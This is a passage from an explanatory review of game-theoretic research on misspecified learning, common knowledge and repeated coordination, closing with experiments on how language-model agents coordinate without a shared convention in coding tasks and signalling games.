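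The experiment works because each agent sees the other's effort. If it didn't, an agent could mistake a change in its partner's effort for an effect of its own effort.

### When learning makes an error worse

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses this process for a single decision-maker who is certain of an inflated view of their own ability and learns about some other quantity. In one example, a team member overrates himself. When the team does worse than he expected, he concludes that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he had thought, and takes more control. This lowers the team's performance, which he sees as further evidence against his teammates.

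Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because a person who can act on what he learns ends up with a less accurate belief than one whose action is fixed. They show that this happens if the best action rises with the unknown quantity but does not rise with ability. The effort example meets a version of this condition, since the best effort depends on t and not on A. They also find that the person's action ends up further from the best one when mistakes reduce output more, because he needs a more pessimistic belief to explain the result.

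Self-defeating learning is hard to detect once beliefs have settled. By then, the person predicts average output correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues show that his beliefs also pass a test that compares the random variation he infers with the variation he should expect. In the effort example, how the estimates change is a better clue. The agents infer a return of 3.25 when they work at 4 and 3.00 when they work at 3, but if their model were right, the inferred return would not depend on their effort.

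Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, report the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. Overconfident subjects repeatedly chose poor actions, misinterpreted the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. The experiment supports the theory for individuals, but only the arithmetic in the effort example shows how two mistaken partners reinforce each other.

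An error in the opposite direction is less harmful. If both agents underestimate A by 6, their results are better than expected at first, and they raise their efforts from 4 to 4.75. The surplus is now spread over more total effort, so their estimate of t falls slightly, and their efforts settle at about 4.65. They lose 0.42 points per round, less than half as much as when they overestimate A by the same amount. Heidhues and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in a simple version of their model, where an underconfident person's loss cannot exceed the size of the initial error, but an overconfident person's loss can be any multiple of it.

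Sometimes a wrong model does no harm in the long run. In the two examples below, this is because the agent is still right about the one quantity that determines its action. Heidhues and colleagues show that if output depends only on effort and the team's total ability, a person who overrates himself will underrate his teammates by just enough to get the total right. He then chooses the best effort, although he misjudges everyone's ability. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a worker faces a tax rate that rises with income. He works too hard if he mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate. But if he wrongly assumes a constant marginal rate and estimates it by fitting a straight line to past tax bills, he works exactly the right amount under the paper's assumptions, because the line's slope is correct on average near the income he earns.

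### Small errors about other agents

In the effort example, a small error about A has a small effect. If both agents overestimate A by 0.1, they settle at an effort of 3.99. Frick and colleagues found that small errors can have much larger effects when agents learn mainly by watching one another.

They study a large population in which people repeatedly choose between two actions, such as buying or not buying a product. Each person receives one private signal about the product's quality at the start. In every round, each person meets someone at random and sees what that person chose. Nobody observes the payoff from their own choices. People differ in their tastes, and everyone has the same slightly wrong idea of how tastes are distributed.

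In a simplified version with invented numbers, quality lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and when everyone believes it is w, a share w of the population buys. People underestimate how much tastes differ, so they slightly overestimate how strongly purchases respond to quality and expect a share of 0.5 + 1.01(w − 0.5) to buy. This forecast is off by at most 0.4 percentage points. Everyone sees the total share of buyers in each round.

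If the true quality is 0.8 and the private signals have led everyone to believe this, 80% of people buy. They had expected 80.3%, so they lower their estimate of quality to 0.797. In the next round 79.7% buy, again slightly less than expected, so they lower their estimate further. It falls to 0.61 after 100 rounds and to 0.515 after 300. If the true quality were 0.2, the estimate would rise towards 0.5 in the same way. Everyone ends up certain of the same medium quality whatever the truth is, and a smaller error would only slow the drift.

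The estimate stops at 0.5 because that is the only belief at which expected and actual purchases agree. The true quality doesn't affect where they agree, since people's choices depend on quality only through what they already believe. Frick and colleagues call such learning *decoupled* from the truth. They prove that for any final belief, there is an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of tastes that leads almost everyone to it. Not every small error has such an extreme result. In general, learning may be able to stop at several beliefs, and the approximate value of the true quality determines which one the population reaches.

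Bohren and Hauser (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for closely related settings, where people act one after another and observe their predecessors. They found that small errors do not prevent the population from learning the truth. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to Bohren and Hauser's assumption that either new public evidence about the truth keeps arriving or some people always act on their private information alone, since either one keeps beliefs connected to the truth. Migrow gives the same explanation in *Strategic Observational Learning* (2023).

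The new evidence has to be strong enough relative to the error. In the product example, suppose people's estimate in each round is a weighted average of the true quality, 0.8, and the estimate they would have drawn from purchases. Their estimate settles at 0.78 if the truth gets 10% of the weight, at 0.65 if it gets 1%, and at 0.53 if it gets 0.1%. Frick and colleagues likewise find that if the continuing evidence is weak enough, small errors can still do nearly as much damage as before.

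Learning is also more robust when there are fewer possible qualities. If quality could only be 0.2 or 0.8, people who saw 80% buy would keep believing in 0.8, because a quality of 0.8 implies that 80.3% buy and a quality of 0.2 implies that 19.7% do. Frick and colleagues show that small enough errors do no harm for any finite number of possible qualities, but the largest harmless error shrinks to zero as that number grows. This protection disappears when everyone observes the same public record of choices instead of meeting others privately.

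Agents with a better model can help the others if they know exactly how common the wrong model is. Frick and colleagues added people who knew both the true distribution of tastes and what the rest believed. If these people also knew exactly what share of the population was mistaken, they learned the true quality, and their purchases kept the mistaken people's beliefs close to it, however few informed people there were. But if they were even slightly wrong about that share, both groups could end up certain of the same false quality.

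The sixteen-round lever game resembles this setting because each agent receives one set of private readings and then sees only its partner's choices. Frick and colleagues' results concern very large populations and endless play, so they do not show that two agents would go wrong in the same way. But they suggest that a team should let its members observe the results of their actions as well as one another's moves.

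### When a wrong model is an advantage

Competition might eliminate wrong models if they reduce payoffs, and *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) examines when it does. In its framework, agents from two groups with different models meet in pairs to play a game. Each agent adopts the belief allowed by its model that best fits the data from all its matches, and a model spreads if the agents that use it earn more on average.

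They find that a wrong model can invade a population whose model is correct. In the most effective invader they construct, agents believe the outcome depends only on their own strategy, which resembles an illusion of control. Such an agent does not adjust to its opponent, so an opponent with a correct model has to adjust to it. The invader gains the way a negotiator who cannot back down does. If the best position to hold varies from game to game, a fixed false belief may not be enough, and the invader may need a wrong model that leads it to different beliefs in different games.

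A model's success can also depend on how common it is. He and Libgober describe cases where users of model A earn more than users of model B against every type of opponent when A is dominant, yet B's users earn more on average when B is dominant. This can happen because B's users learn from different data when they mostly meet one another, and may form more profitable beliefs.

These advantages come at an opponent's expense, and a team with a shared reward has no opponent within it. In the effort example, a mistaken agent always receives the same output as its partner, so it cannot gain by making the partner adjust. For the same reason, comparing the partners' scores would not reveal which one had the wrong model. Only a comparison between teams would show the effect of the wrong model, because teams with no mistaken members lose nothing, while those with one lose 0.35 points per round and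 those with two lose 1 point.

Two agents can still benefit jointly from ignoring each other. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If both understood how demand depends on the two prices, each would charge 4 and earn 32. Their combined earnings would be highest if both charged 6, which would earn them 36 each. But each would then be tempted to undercut the other, because charging 4.5 while its rival charged 6 would earn it 40.5.

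Suppose both firms use a program that ignores the rival and estimates sales from its own price alone. If the two programs vary their prices independently, each correctly estimates that it loses 2 sales for every unit it adds to its price, and both settle at 4. If they raise and lower their prices together, each estimates that it loses only 1, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. Each program therefore estimates its sales as 12 − p and charges 6, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. If the rival's price tends to move half as far as its own, both settle at 4.8.

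In 2021, Hansen, Misra and Pai described pricing algorithms that ignore their rivals and end up with higher joint profits. The algorithms are not designed to collude, but each has a wrong model that fits its data. An algorithm that took its rival into account would learn that undercutting is profitable, and competition would bring the price back down.

The error benefits the sellers and harms their customers. In the example, when the price rises from 4 to 6, the two sellers earn 8 points more in total. Customers pay 50% more per unit and buy 25% fewer units, which reduces their consumer surplus by 28 points.

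## Whether repeated play can restore common knowledge

The learners in the last section failed because their models left out the truth. Agents with correct models can also fail to coordinate if each is slightly unsure what the other knows. In a single encounter, even a tiny doubt can prevent an outcome that both agents want. Repeated encounters give them time to resolve the doubt, and several theorems describe when they succeed.

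### A message without a confirmation

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who each choose A or B. A is the right choice for both on most days, and B is on the others. Only player 1 learns which kind of day it is. On a B day, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

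Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both players earn 2 if both make the right choice, that a player who chooses B alone loses 3, and that everything else pays 0. If 1% of messages get lost, the computers send 100 messages on an average B day. Both players then know that it is a B day, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They still both choose A:

1. On an A day, player 1 chooses A.
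2. If player 2 has received nothing, it is probably an A day, so player 2 chooses A.
3. If player 1 has sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. Choosing B would therefore earn at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51. Choosing A earns at least 0, so player 1 chooses A.
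4. The same calculation applies to player 2 after one message, to player 1 after two, and so on for any number.

The players would do far better with a simpler rule. If player 1 chose B on every B day and player 2 chose B after receiving any message, they would match on 99% of B days. But this rule is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would abandon it whenever no confirmation came.

### Slightly different readings of the same payoff

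The players' doubts can also come from their readings of the payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, study games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, set out their best-known example, in which two players decide whether to invest:

| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
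| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

If both players knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, it would be an equilibrium for both to invest and another for neither to invest. In the game with errors, each player gets a private reading x, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before the readings, every value of θ is equally likely.

Suppose that the partner invests only if its reading is above some cutoff k. A player with reading x then expects investing to pay

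x − Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second term is the chance that the partner's reading is below k. At x = k this chance is 1/2, so both players can use the same cutoff only if k = 1/2.

Morris and Shin also show that no other strategy survives step-by-step elimination. A player with a reading below 0 never invests. A player with a reading just above 0 thinks its partner may well have one below 0, so it does not invest either. With σ = 0.1, this reasoning rules out investing below 0.15, then 0.25, then 0.31, and so on up to 0.5. With σ = 0.01, the steps are smaller and it takes about two dozen to pass 0.3, but the limit is the same. The same reasoning, starting from high readings, rules out not investing above 0.5. Players can reach the same choice without going through these steps by assuming that their partner is equally likely to invest or not.

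This result weakens the case for modelling the noise. For very small errors, the table compares noise-free agents that invest whenever their reading is positive with noise-aware agents that follow the equilibrium.

| Pair | Score at θ = 0.3 | Average score over θ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two noise-free agents | 0.3 each | 0.50 each |
| Two noise-aware agents | 0 each | 0.375 each |
| A noise-free agent and a noise-aware one | −0.7 and 0 | 0 and 0.375 |

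The noise-aware agents miss a profitable investment because each expects the other to follow the equilibrium. If one of them knew its partner was noise-free, it would invest at any reading above about 0.03 (with σ = 0.01), and both would earn 0.3.

The result also depends on how much the players know in common beforehand. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, considers the case where they share a normal prior for θ with standard deviation τ. The equilibrium is unique if

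σ / (τ² √(1 + α)) < √(2π), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If both players know that θ is close to 0.3, with τ = 0.05, and their readings have an error of σ = 0.03, the left side is 9.1 and the right side is 2.5. Investing at 0.3 is then an equilibrium again, but not investing is one too. Morris and Shin use the importance of shared information to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce what everyone already knows. Each trader learns from the announcement what the others are likely to believe.

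### Why a team cannot lose by modelling noise correctly

The rescue robots share one reward, which makes their position different. A noise-free pair follows two policies, π_A⁰ and π_B⁰, that turn each robot's version of the task into actions. Noise-aware robots receive the same versions, so they could follow the same policies and would earn the same score. If they choose the pair of policies with the highest expected score, then

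max E[J(π_A(E_A), π_B(E_B), E*)] ≥ E[J(π_A⁰(E_A), π_B⁰(E_B), E*)].

The guarantee holds only on average, so the noise-aware pair may still do worse on a particular day. It also requires a correct model of the noise, a single shared score, and two policies that the designers choose to fit each other.

The investing game has no shared score. If the players split their total earnings equally, each player earns θ when both invest and loses (1 − θ)/2 when only one does. At θ = 0.3, a player that thinks its partner is equally likely to invest or not expects −0.025 from investing and −0.175 from not investing, so it invests. The elimination argument then gives a cutoff of 0 instead of 1/2, and noise-aware agents invest whenever investing is worthwhile.

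Sharing the score also makes the simple rule work in the e-mail game. If both players lose 3 when only one chooses B, a player 1 that has received no confirmation expects −0.51 from B and −1.49 from A, because player 2 may have received the message and chosen B. Player 1 therefore follows the rule and chooses B. But always choosing A is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to choose B. Two noise-aware agents could settle on it and do worse than a noise-free pair, even with a shared score and a correct model.

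Common knowledge can matter even when the players share their losses. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) studies games in which two players decide whether and when to attack, and a lone attack harms both. It describes the equilibria in terms of what the players commonly know, however they learn and communicate.

### When private learning becomes common knowledge

Players often cannot reach exact common knowledge, so theorists use an approximate version. An event is *common q-belief* if both players give it a probability of at least q, both give a probability of at least q to both doing so, and so on without end. In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) ask whether two players who each learn a fact from private signals will eventually have common q-belief in it for every q below 1. They call this common learning.

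An earlier draft, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006), gives an example of why common knowledge matters. Two players can each wait, which pays 0, or choose one of two actions. If both choose the right action, they earn 1 each. Otherwise, anyone who acted loses c. Acting is worthwhile for a player only if they assign a probability of at least c/(c + 1) to both players choosing the right action. If c is 9, this threshold is 0.9, so the players need common 0.9-belief about which action is right.

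Under their theorem, private learning leads to common learning if each player has a finite set of possible signals and the signals are drawn from the same distribution in every period, independently of earlier periods. In the simplest case, the two players' signals are also independent of each other. Suppose each robot gets one report a day about which of two sites is passable, and each report is right 70% of the time. After 60 days, a robot is more than 99% sure of the right site in 99.5% of cases. Let F be the event that the north site is passable and both robots are more than 99% sure of it. Whenever F occurs, each robot gives F a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98%. Each can therefore expect the other to expect F, and so on, which makes F common 0.98-belief.

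If the robots' reports are correlated, a robot with unusual reports will expect its partner's to be unusual too. The proof shows that this effect shrinks with each level of expectation. Suppose that each robot should see "clear" on 60% of days, that the correlation is 0.5, and that A has seen it on 70%. A expects B to have seen it on 65% of days, and expects B to expect that A has seen it on 62.5%. Expectations at higher levels move closer to 60%, so they support A's conclusion about the site.

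Common learning can fail when the set of signals is infinite. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example in which the signals resemble message counts in the e-mail game. Each agent eventually learns the truth, but the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs do not converge to common knowledge of it. Even extremely simple dependence over time can also prevent common learning, according to *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence*. A finite set of sensor readings is therefore not enough for the theorem to cover robots whose reports all go wrong during a week-long dust storm.

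Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, considers players whose signals cannot distinguish every state. Suppose there are three states, A can tell only whether it is state 1, and B can tell only whether it is state 3. In state 1, both know that it is not state 3. But this is not common knowledge, because B cannot rule out state 2, in which A would be unable to rule out state 3.

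In larger groups, it can matter who shares information with whom. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026), agents coordinate with their neighbours after learning the private signals of everyone within distance r. As r grows, every agent learns the state. Agents on a two-dimensional grid also achieve a network version of common learning. Agents on a line do not, and in equilibrium they play only the safe action.

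The paper traces the difference to the number of signals that neighbours do not share. On a line, each neighbour has just one signal that the other lacks, however large r is. On a grid where distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, each has 2r + 1 such signals. An agent on the grid that has seen misleading signals can therefore expect its neighbour to have plenty of other evidence, whereas on the line the neighbour has probably been misled too.

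### Coordinating repeatedly on private evidence

Players may not act on the state even after they have commonly learned it. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) studies two players who decide in every period whether to invest, at a cost c between 0 and 1. Investing returns 1 if the state is high and the other player also invests, and nothing otherwise. The state never changes, and each player gets a private signal about it in every period, regardless of what either has chosen. Each player sees the other's past choices but not the payoffs.

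The players commonly learn the state whatever strategies they use. Yet never investing remains an equilibrium, because a player that expects its partner to stay out will stay out too. Basu and colleagues therefore prove that good equilibria exist, without claiming that players will reach one. For any cost and any degree of patience, there are equilibria in which both players eventually make the right choice and keep to it, with probability 1. Their strategies work as follows:

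1. Both players wait for a fixed number of periods while they collect signals.
2. Each then invests if it is confident enough that the state is high, and they continue for as long as both invest.
3. If either does not invest, both wait for a number of periods fixed in advance for that date, and then try again.

The wait discourages a player from skipping a period just to collect more evidence. It must also be long enough for players to recover from the worst possible run of signals. The later that run came, the more pessimistic it would leave them. Suppose that investing costs 0.5, that each period counts for 90% of the one before, and that each player may fail to invest up to 5% of the time when the state is high. The conditions in the proof then require a wait of at least 46 periods after every failure. After such a wait, a player invests if it believes the probability of the high state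 is above 0.55, and it never invests if it believes that probability is below 0.09.

At that degree of patience, a payoff 46 periods away is worth less than 1% of the same payoff now, so impatient players can eventually coordinate but gain very little from it. A second theorem shows that if the players are patient enough, their scores can come arbitrarily close to those of players who knew the state from the start.

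Agents can sometimes coordinate without learning the task. In the lever game, the coin-tossing agents settled on the same lever because each saw the other's choices, even though they did not commonly learn what any lever was worth.

### When private histories come apart

Repetition can also create disagreement if players act on slightly different records of the past. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) distinguishes public monitoring, where all players see the same signal about the last round, from *private monitoring*, where each player sees only its own signal. Mailath and Morris (2002, 2006) examined private signals that nearly always agree, so that players are tempted to treat them as public.

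Suppose two robots, A and B, hear a daily broadcast of "clear" or "danger" and must go to the same site. One rule is to start in the north and change sites at every "danger". Another is to go north after "clear" and south after "danger". On day 2, B mishears the broadcast.

| Day | A hears | B hears | Sites of A and B if they change at each "danger" | Sites of A and B if they use only the latest broadcast |
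|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Clear | North, north | North, north |
| 2 | Danger | Clear | South, north | South, north |
| 3 | Clear | Clear | South, north | North, north |
| 4 | Danger | Danger | North, south | South, south |
| 5 | Clear | Clear | North, south | North, north |

Under the first rule, the robots stay at different sites until one of them mishears again, although they hear the same broadcasts from day 3 onwards. If each robot mishears 1% of broadcasts, the chance that they are at different sites is 17% on day 10 and 49% on day 100. Under the second rule, that chance is 2% every day.

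Mailath and Morris found that bounded memory solves this problem. If behaviour depends only on the last few signals, players who have seen the same signals for that long will act together again, whatever happened before. For general nearly public signals, they showed that bounded memory is essentially the only way to keep later play coordinated. The robots' broadcast also does not depend on their own actions. In tit-for-tat, by contrast, each player's move becomes the other's next signal, so an accident can keep affecting later rounds even though the strategy remembers only one round.

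Public messages can give the players a common record. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024), players report their private signals to everyone after each round. Each player then acts on the shared history of messages and ignores its own private history. The equilibria are uniformly strict, meaning that any departure that affects the outcome lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. If the robots told each other daily what they had heard, they would discover B's mistake on day 2, provided that the exchange was reliable.

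Repetition loses most of its effect when the signals carry very little information about any one player, as often happens in large groups. Pai and colleagues prove that play in every round must then be close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, because players cannot reward or punish behaviour they can hardly detect.

### What the players must already share

None of these results starts from nothing. Each assumes that the players have some things in common from the beginning:

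| Result | What the players already share |
|---|---|
| E-mail game | The payoffs, the chance of each kind of day and the rate at which messages get lost |
| Global game | The prior for θ, how payoffs depend on it and the distribution of errors |
| Common learning | The list of possible facts, the prior and the way each fact produces both players' signals |
| Repeated coordination | The same, plus the payoffs, an exact view of each other's choices and the schedule of waits |
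| Bounded memory | A rule for acting on recent signals, and signals that nearly always agree |
| Public messages | The signal distributions, the meaning of each message and a channel that everyone hears alike |

The schedule of waits is a particular problem for zero-shot coordination because many schedules satisfy the conditions of Basu and colleagues' proof. Two designers who had both read the proof could still choose different schedules.

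A shared model of the signals matters even more. Suppose that A and B receive the same public reports, and that 60% of them are "clear". A is programmed to expect 70% "clear" reports in the high state and 40% in the low one, while B is programmed to expect 80% and 50%. Each settles on the explanation that fits best, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. After 100 reports, A puts the odds at about 350 to 1 in favour of the high state, while B puts them at about 4,700 to 1 in favour of the low one. If both are noise-free, each is certain that the other agrees. A invests, B does not, and further reports make both more confident.

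## What happens with language-model agents

The two robots in the last example reached opposite conclusions because their designers had programmed them to expect different reports. Language-model agents can disagree in a similar way without such programming. A written task description usually leaves some details unspecified, and each agent fills them in from its own training and instructions, often without allowing for a partner that fills them in differently.

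Four studies test parts of this problem. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) removed details from a programming task that two agents had to share. In the games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), every agent had the full rules but did not know which convention its partner would use. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that misjudged how their partners reason. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of agents solve mazes, with each agent seeing only half of the maze.

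| Study | What the agents got wrong or did not know | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Chacón Sartori | The task: details were missing, and the agents had opposite habits for filling them in | None |
| Hayler and colleagues | The partner: which convention it would use | One round in some games, ten in others |
| Mu and colleagues | The partner: how deeply it reasons | 15 rounds |
| Davidson and colleagues | The state, and the partner's notation | One conversation of up to 50 turns |

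None of the four gives two agents conflicting versions of the same payoffs and then has them play repeatedly, so none directly compares noise-free with noise-aware agents. Several of their results still closely match the lever calculations.

### When the specification leaves details out

Chacón Sartori had two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write half the methods of a Python class, a unit of code whose methods all work on the same stored data. The agents could not communicate, so their halves would work together only if both assumed the same data format. Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to always use lists, which keep entries in order, and the other to always use dictionaries, which file entries under a key. A program then joined the halves and ran the class's tests. For comparison, a single agent without either instruction wrote the whole class.

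The 51 tasks came in four levels of detail. These are the average shares of tests passed:

| What the description contained | One agent | Two agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full text without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Simplified text that named no data formats | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
| Method names and arguments only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

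Removing detail lowered the pair's performance by 34 percentage points and the single agent's by 33. The pair did about 30 points worse than the single agent at every level of detail, including the full text, so missing detail can explain only part of the gap. Results with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar.

Some of the pair's disadvantage came from the design of the comparison, in which only the single agent could see the constructor, the code that sets up the stored data. When Chacón Sartori showed it to all the agents, the pair passed 71% of tests with the full text, against 88% for the single agent. Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining gap to the difficulty of writing compatible code independently. But both agents in the pair still had opposing instructions, so this test cannot separate that difficulty from the effect of the instructions. A pair without them would have been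 a useful control.

In another experiment, two agents each wrote half of the code from method names and arguments alone, and a third agent merged the halves. When the third agent had no more information than the first two, the merged code passed 53% of tests, with or without a report listing the conflicts between the halves. When it had the full specification, the merged code passed 89% without the report and 82% with it. A conflict report shows that one half uses lists and the other dictionaries, but not which format the tests require.

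A single agent that writes the whole class from the same text scored 56% and 88%, close to the merging agent's scores. The merging agent may therefore have succeeded by rewriting the class instead of reconciling the two halves. If so, the specification helped because one agent had all the necessary information and made every decision.

### Rival conventions that each seem natural

Agents can fail even when they have the same complete rules. In the Cat and Dog game, Alice sees a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning on a light or leaving it off, but the rules do not specify which signal means which animal. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees the team a final score of 5. Alice can instead end the game and earn the team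 1 point, or Bob can decline to guess and earn it half a point.

Suppose Alice believes that Bob will guess, and that he will read her signal correctly with probability q. Signalling then earns 20q − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. Without a shared convention, q is 1/2 and signalling earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used "light on" for a cat, although it acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer this. GPT-5.2 played Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and guessed wrong. Both models had the right payoffs and rules, but each wrongly treated its own convention as shared, much as a noise-free agent treats its own readings.

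Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that could play either role. Programs averaged 9.8 points when paired with themselves, 2.4 with another program from the same model, and −0.5 with a program from a different model, although every prompt had asked for programs that would work with independently written partners.

Playing against a copy did not solve the problem for agents that chose their actions during the game. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5. When the experimenters told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In most of the other games, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

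Changes in wording also affected play, even when the payoffs stayed the same. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, changed how often models removed the wall. Programs often relied on alphabetical order, which the German translation reversed because "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Labels can interfere even when one choice pays the most. In another game, one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both programs had chosen it, but programs from Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying one, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

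More reasoning did not reliably help. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when playing Alice:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

All three improved with more effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol still removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's scores fell from 3.2 points at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the smaller models were more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled.

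A short set of written principles had a much larger effect. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signalling convention or division of roles that an equivalent one could replace. With this instruction, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game, though each pairing played only five games. Agents given examples of good play from other games did not score as reliably. Developers must agree on the text beforehand, which zero-shot coordination allows.

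### Why caution costs more over ten rounds

The same principles can prevent agents from learning a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, two coloured levers replace the animals and two symbols replace the light. Revealing the right lever every round earns 50 points, and using a shared convention earns up to 100.

Here an arbitrary signal is worth trying. In the first round, it is as likely to lose 10 points as to earn 10. But if Alice keeps the same code and Bob corrects his reading after a miss, they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90. Over n rounds, trying the signal earns 10(n − 1) points on average and revealing every time earns 5n, so trying the signal is better if there are at least three rounds.

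Without the principles, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both pairs scored exactly 50. They avoided the risk of a first miss but gave up the chance to learn from it. Hayler and colleagues still prefer this outcome to the opposite failure, in which agents rely on conventions that their partners do not share.

That failure was common among programs written before play. The table shows average scores for the ten-round game and for a version with scrambled signals, in which Alice pressed one of two buttons without knowing which symbol Bob would see.

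| Game | Program paired with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ten rounds, with the principles | 63.1 | 40.2 | 36.2 |
| Scrambled signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Scrambled signals, with the principles | 65.3 | 39.5 | 43.7 |

In the ordinary game, programs from different models averaged only about half of the 50 points they could have guaranteed themselves. Two published examples suggest why. A program from Grok 4.1 Fast matched symbols to levers in the order the instructions listed them, so a square meant blue. One from Gemini 3 Pro used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. Grok's program ignored past rounds by design, and Gemini's had no way to revise its code. If paired as described, they would miss every time and lose 100 points. If Bob's program had reversed its reading after the first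 miss, they would have earned 80.

Scrambling the signals made the labels useless as a convention, so Bob had to learn from earlier rounds what each symbol meant. Programs from different models then scored about twice as much on average as in the ordinary game. The averages are too uncertain to show how large the improvement was, but an improvement makes sense if assuming a convention had discouraged learning in the ordinary game.

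Hayler and colleagues also tested a ten-round lever game with five equally good levers and 1 point for each match. Each agent saw the levers in its own shuffled order, so the agents could not use the levers' numbers to coordinate. The coin-tossing rule from the earlier lever game would average 8.4 points in this game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2, and two of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1.

Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.3 points when paired with a copy of themselves and 9.2 when paired with one another. A pair that never recovers from a first miss would average 2, while a pair that always meets by the second round would average 9.2. Copies of one program probably keep missing because they respond to a miss in the same way, while different programs may respond in complementary ways. The 9.2 average comes from only three pairings.

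### When agents misjudge how their partner reasons

Mu and colleagues studied repeated misses more systematically. In their game, two agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and earn 5 points each if their choices differ. Every game starts from a miss. The experimenters prompted copies of LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, to reason about the partner at a fixed depth. Suppose that both have just chosen A:

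- A depth-0 agent responds to the partner's last choice and switches to B.
- A depth-1 agent expects a depth-0 partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- A depth-2 agent expects a depth-1 partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Although each agent has the correct payoffs, an error about the partner's depth is enough to keep the pair from coordinating. The table gives scores out of 75 for agents that remembered only the last round and for agents that saw a running count of all their partner's choices.

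| Depths of the two agents | Response to a miss | Score with the last round | Score with all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both switch | 0 | 11.7 |
| 0 and 2 | Both switch | 0 | 16.0 or 22.0, depending on which agent was player 1 |
| 2 and 2 | Both switch | 0 | 12.3 |
| 1 and 1 | Both stay | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | One switches | 75 | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | One switches | 75 | 75 |

A longer memory helped the switching pairs a little. As they alternated, the counts for A and B became nearly equal, and random variation in the model's choices sometimes broke the pattern. Boutilier's counting agents escaped in a similar way, through ties. Two depth-1 agents never escaped, because each kept waiting for the other to move.

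Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that predicts the partner's move at all three depths and tracks which predictions come true. One version always follows the depth with the best record. It scored 75 points with partners of depth 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of depth 1, so it adjusted after at most one miss. But two such agents scored 0 together, because they adjusted at the same time. A second version chooses among the depths at random, favouring those with better records. Two of these agents averaged 68.2 points when they remembered only the last round and 64.3 when they remembered all rounds.

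Most of this gain may come from the randomness. An agent that followed the coin-tossing rule would average 70 points in the one-round-memory game, whether its partner had a fixed depth or also followed the rule. Estimating the partner's depth therefore adds at most 5 points to that average.

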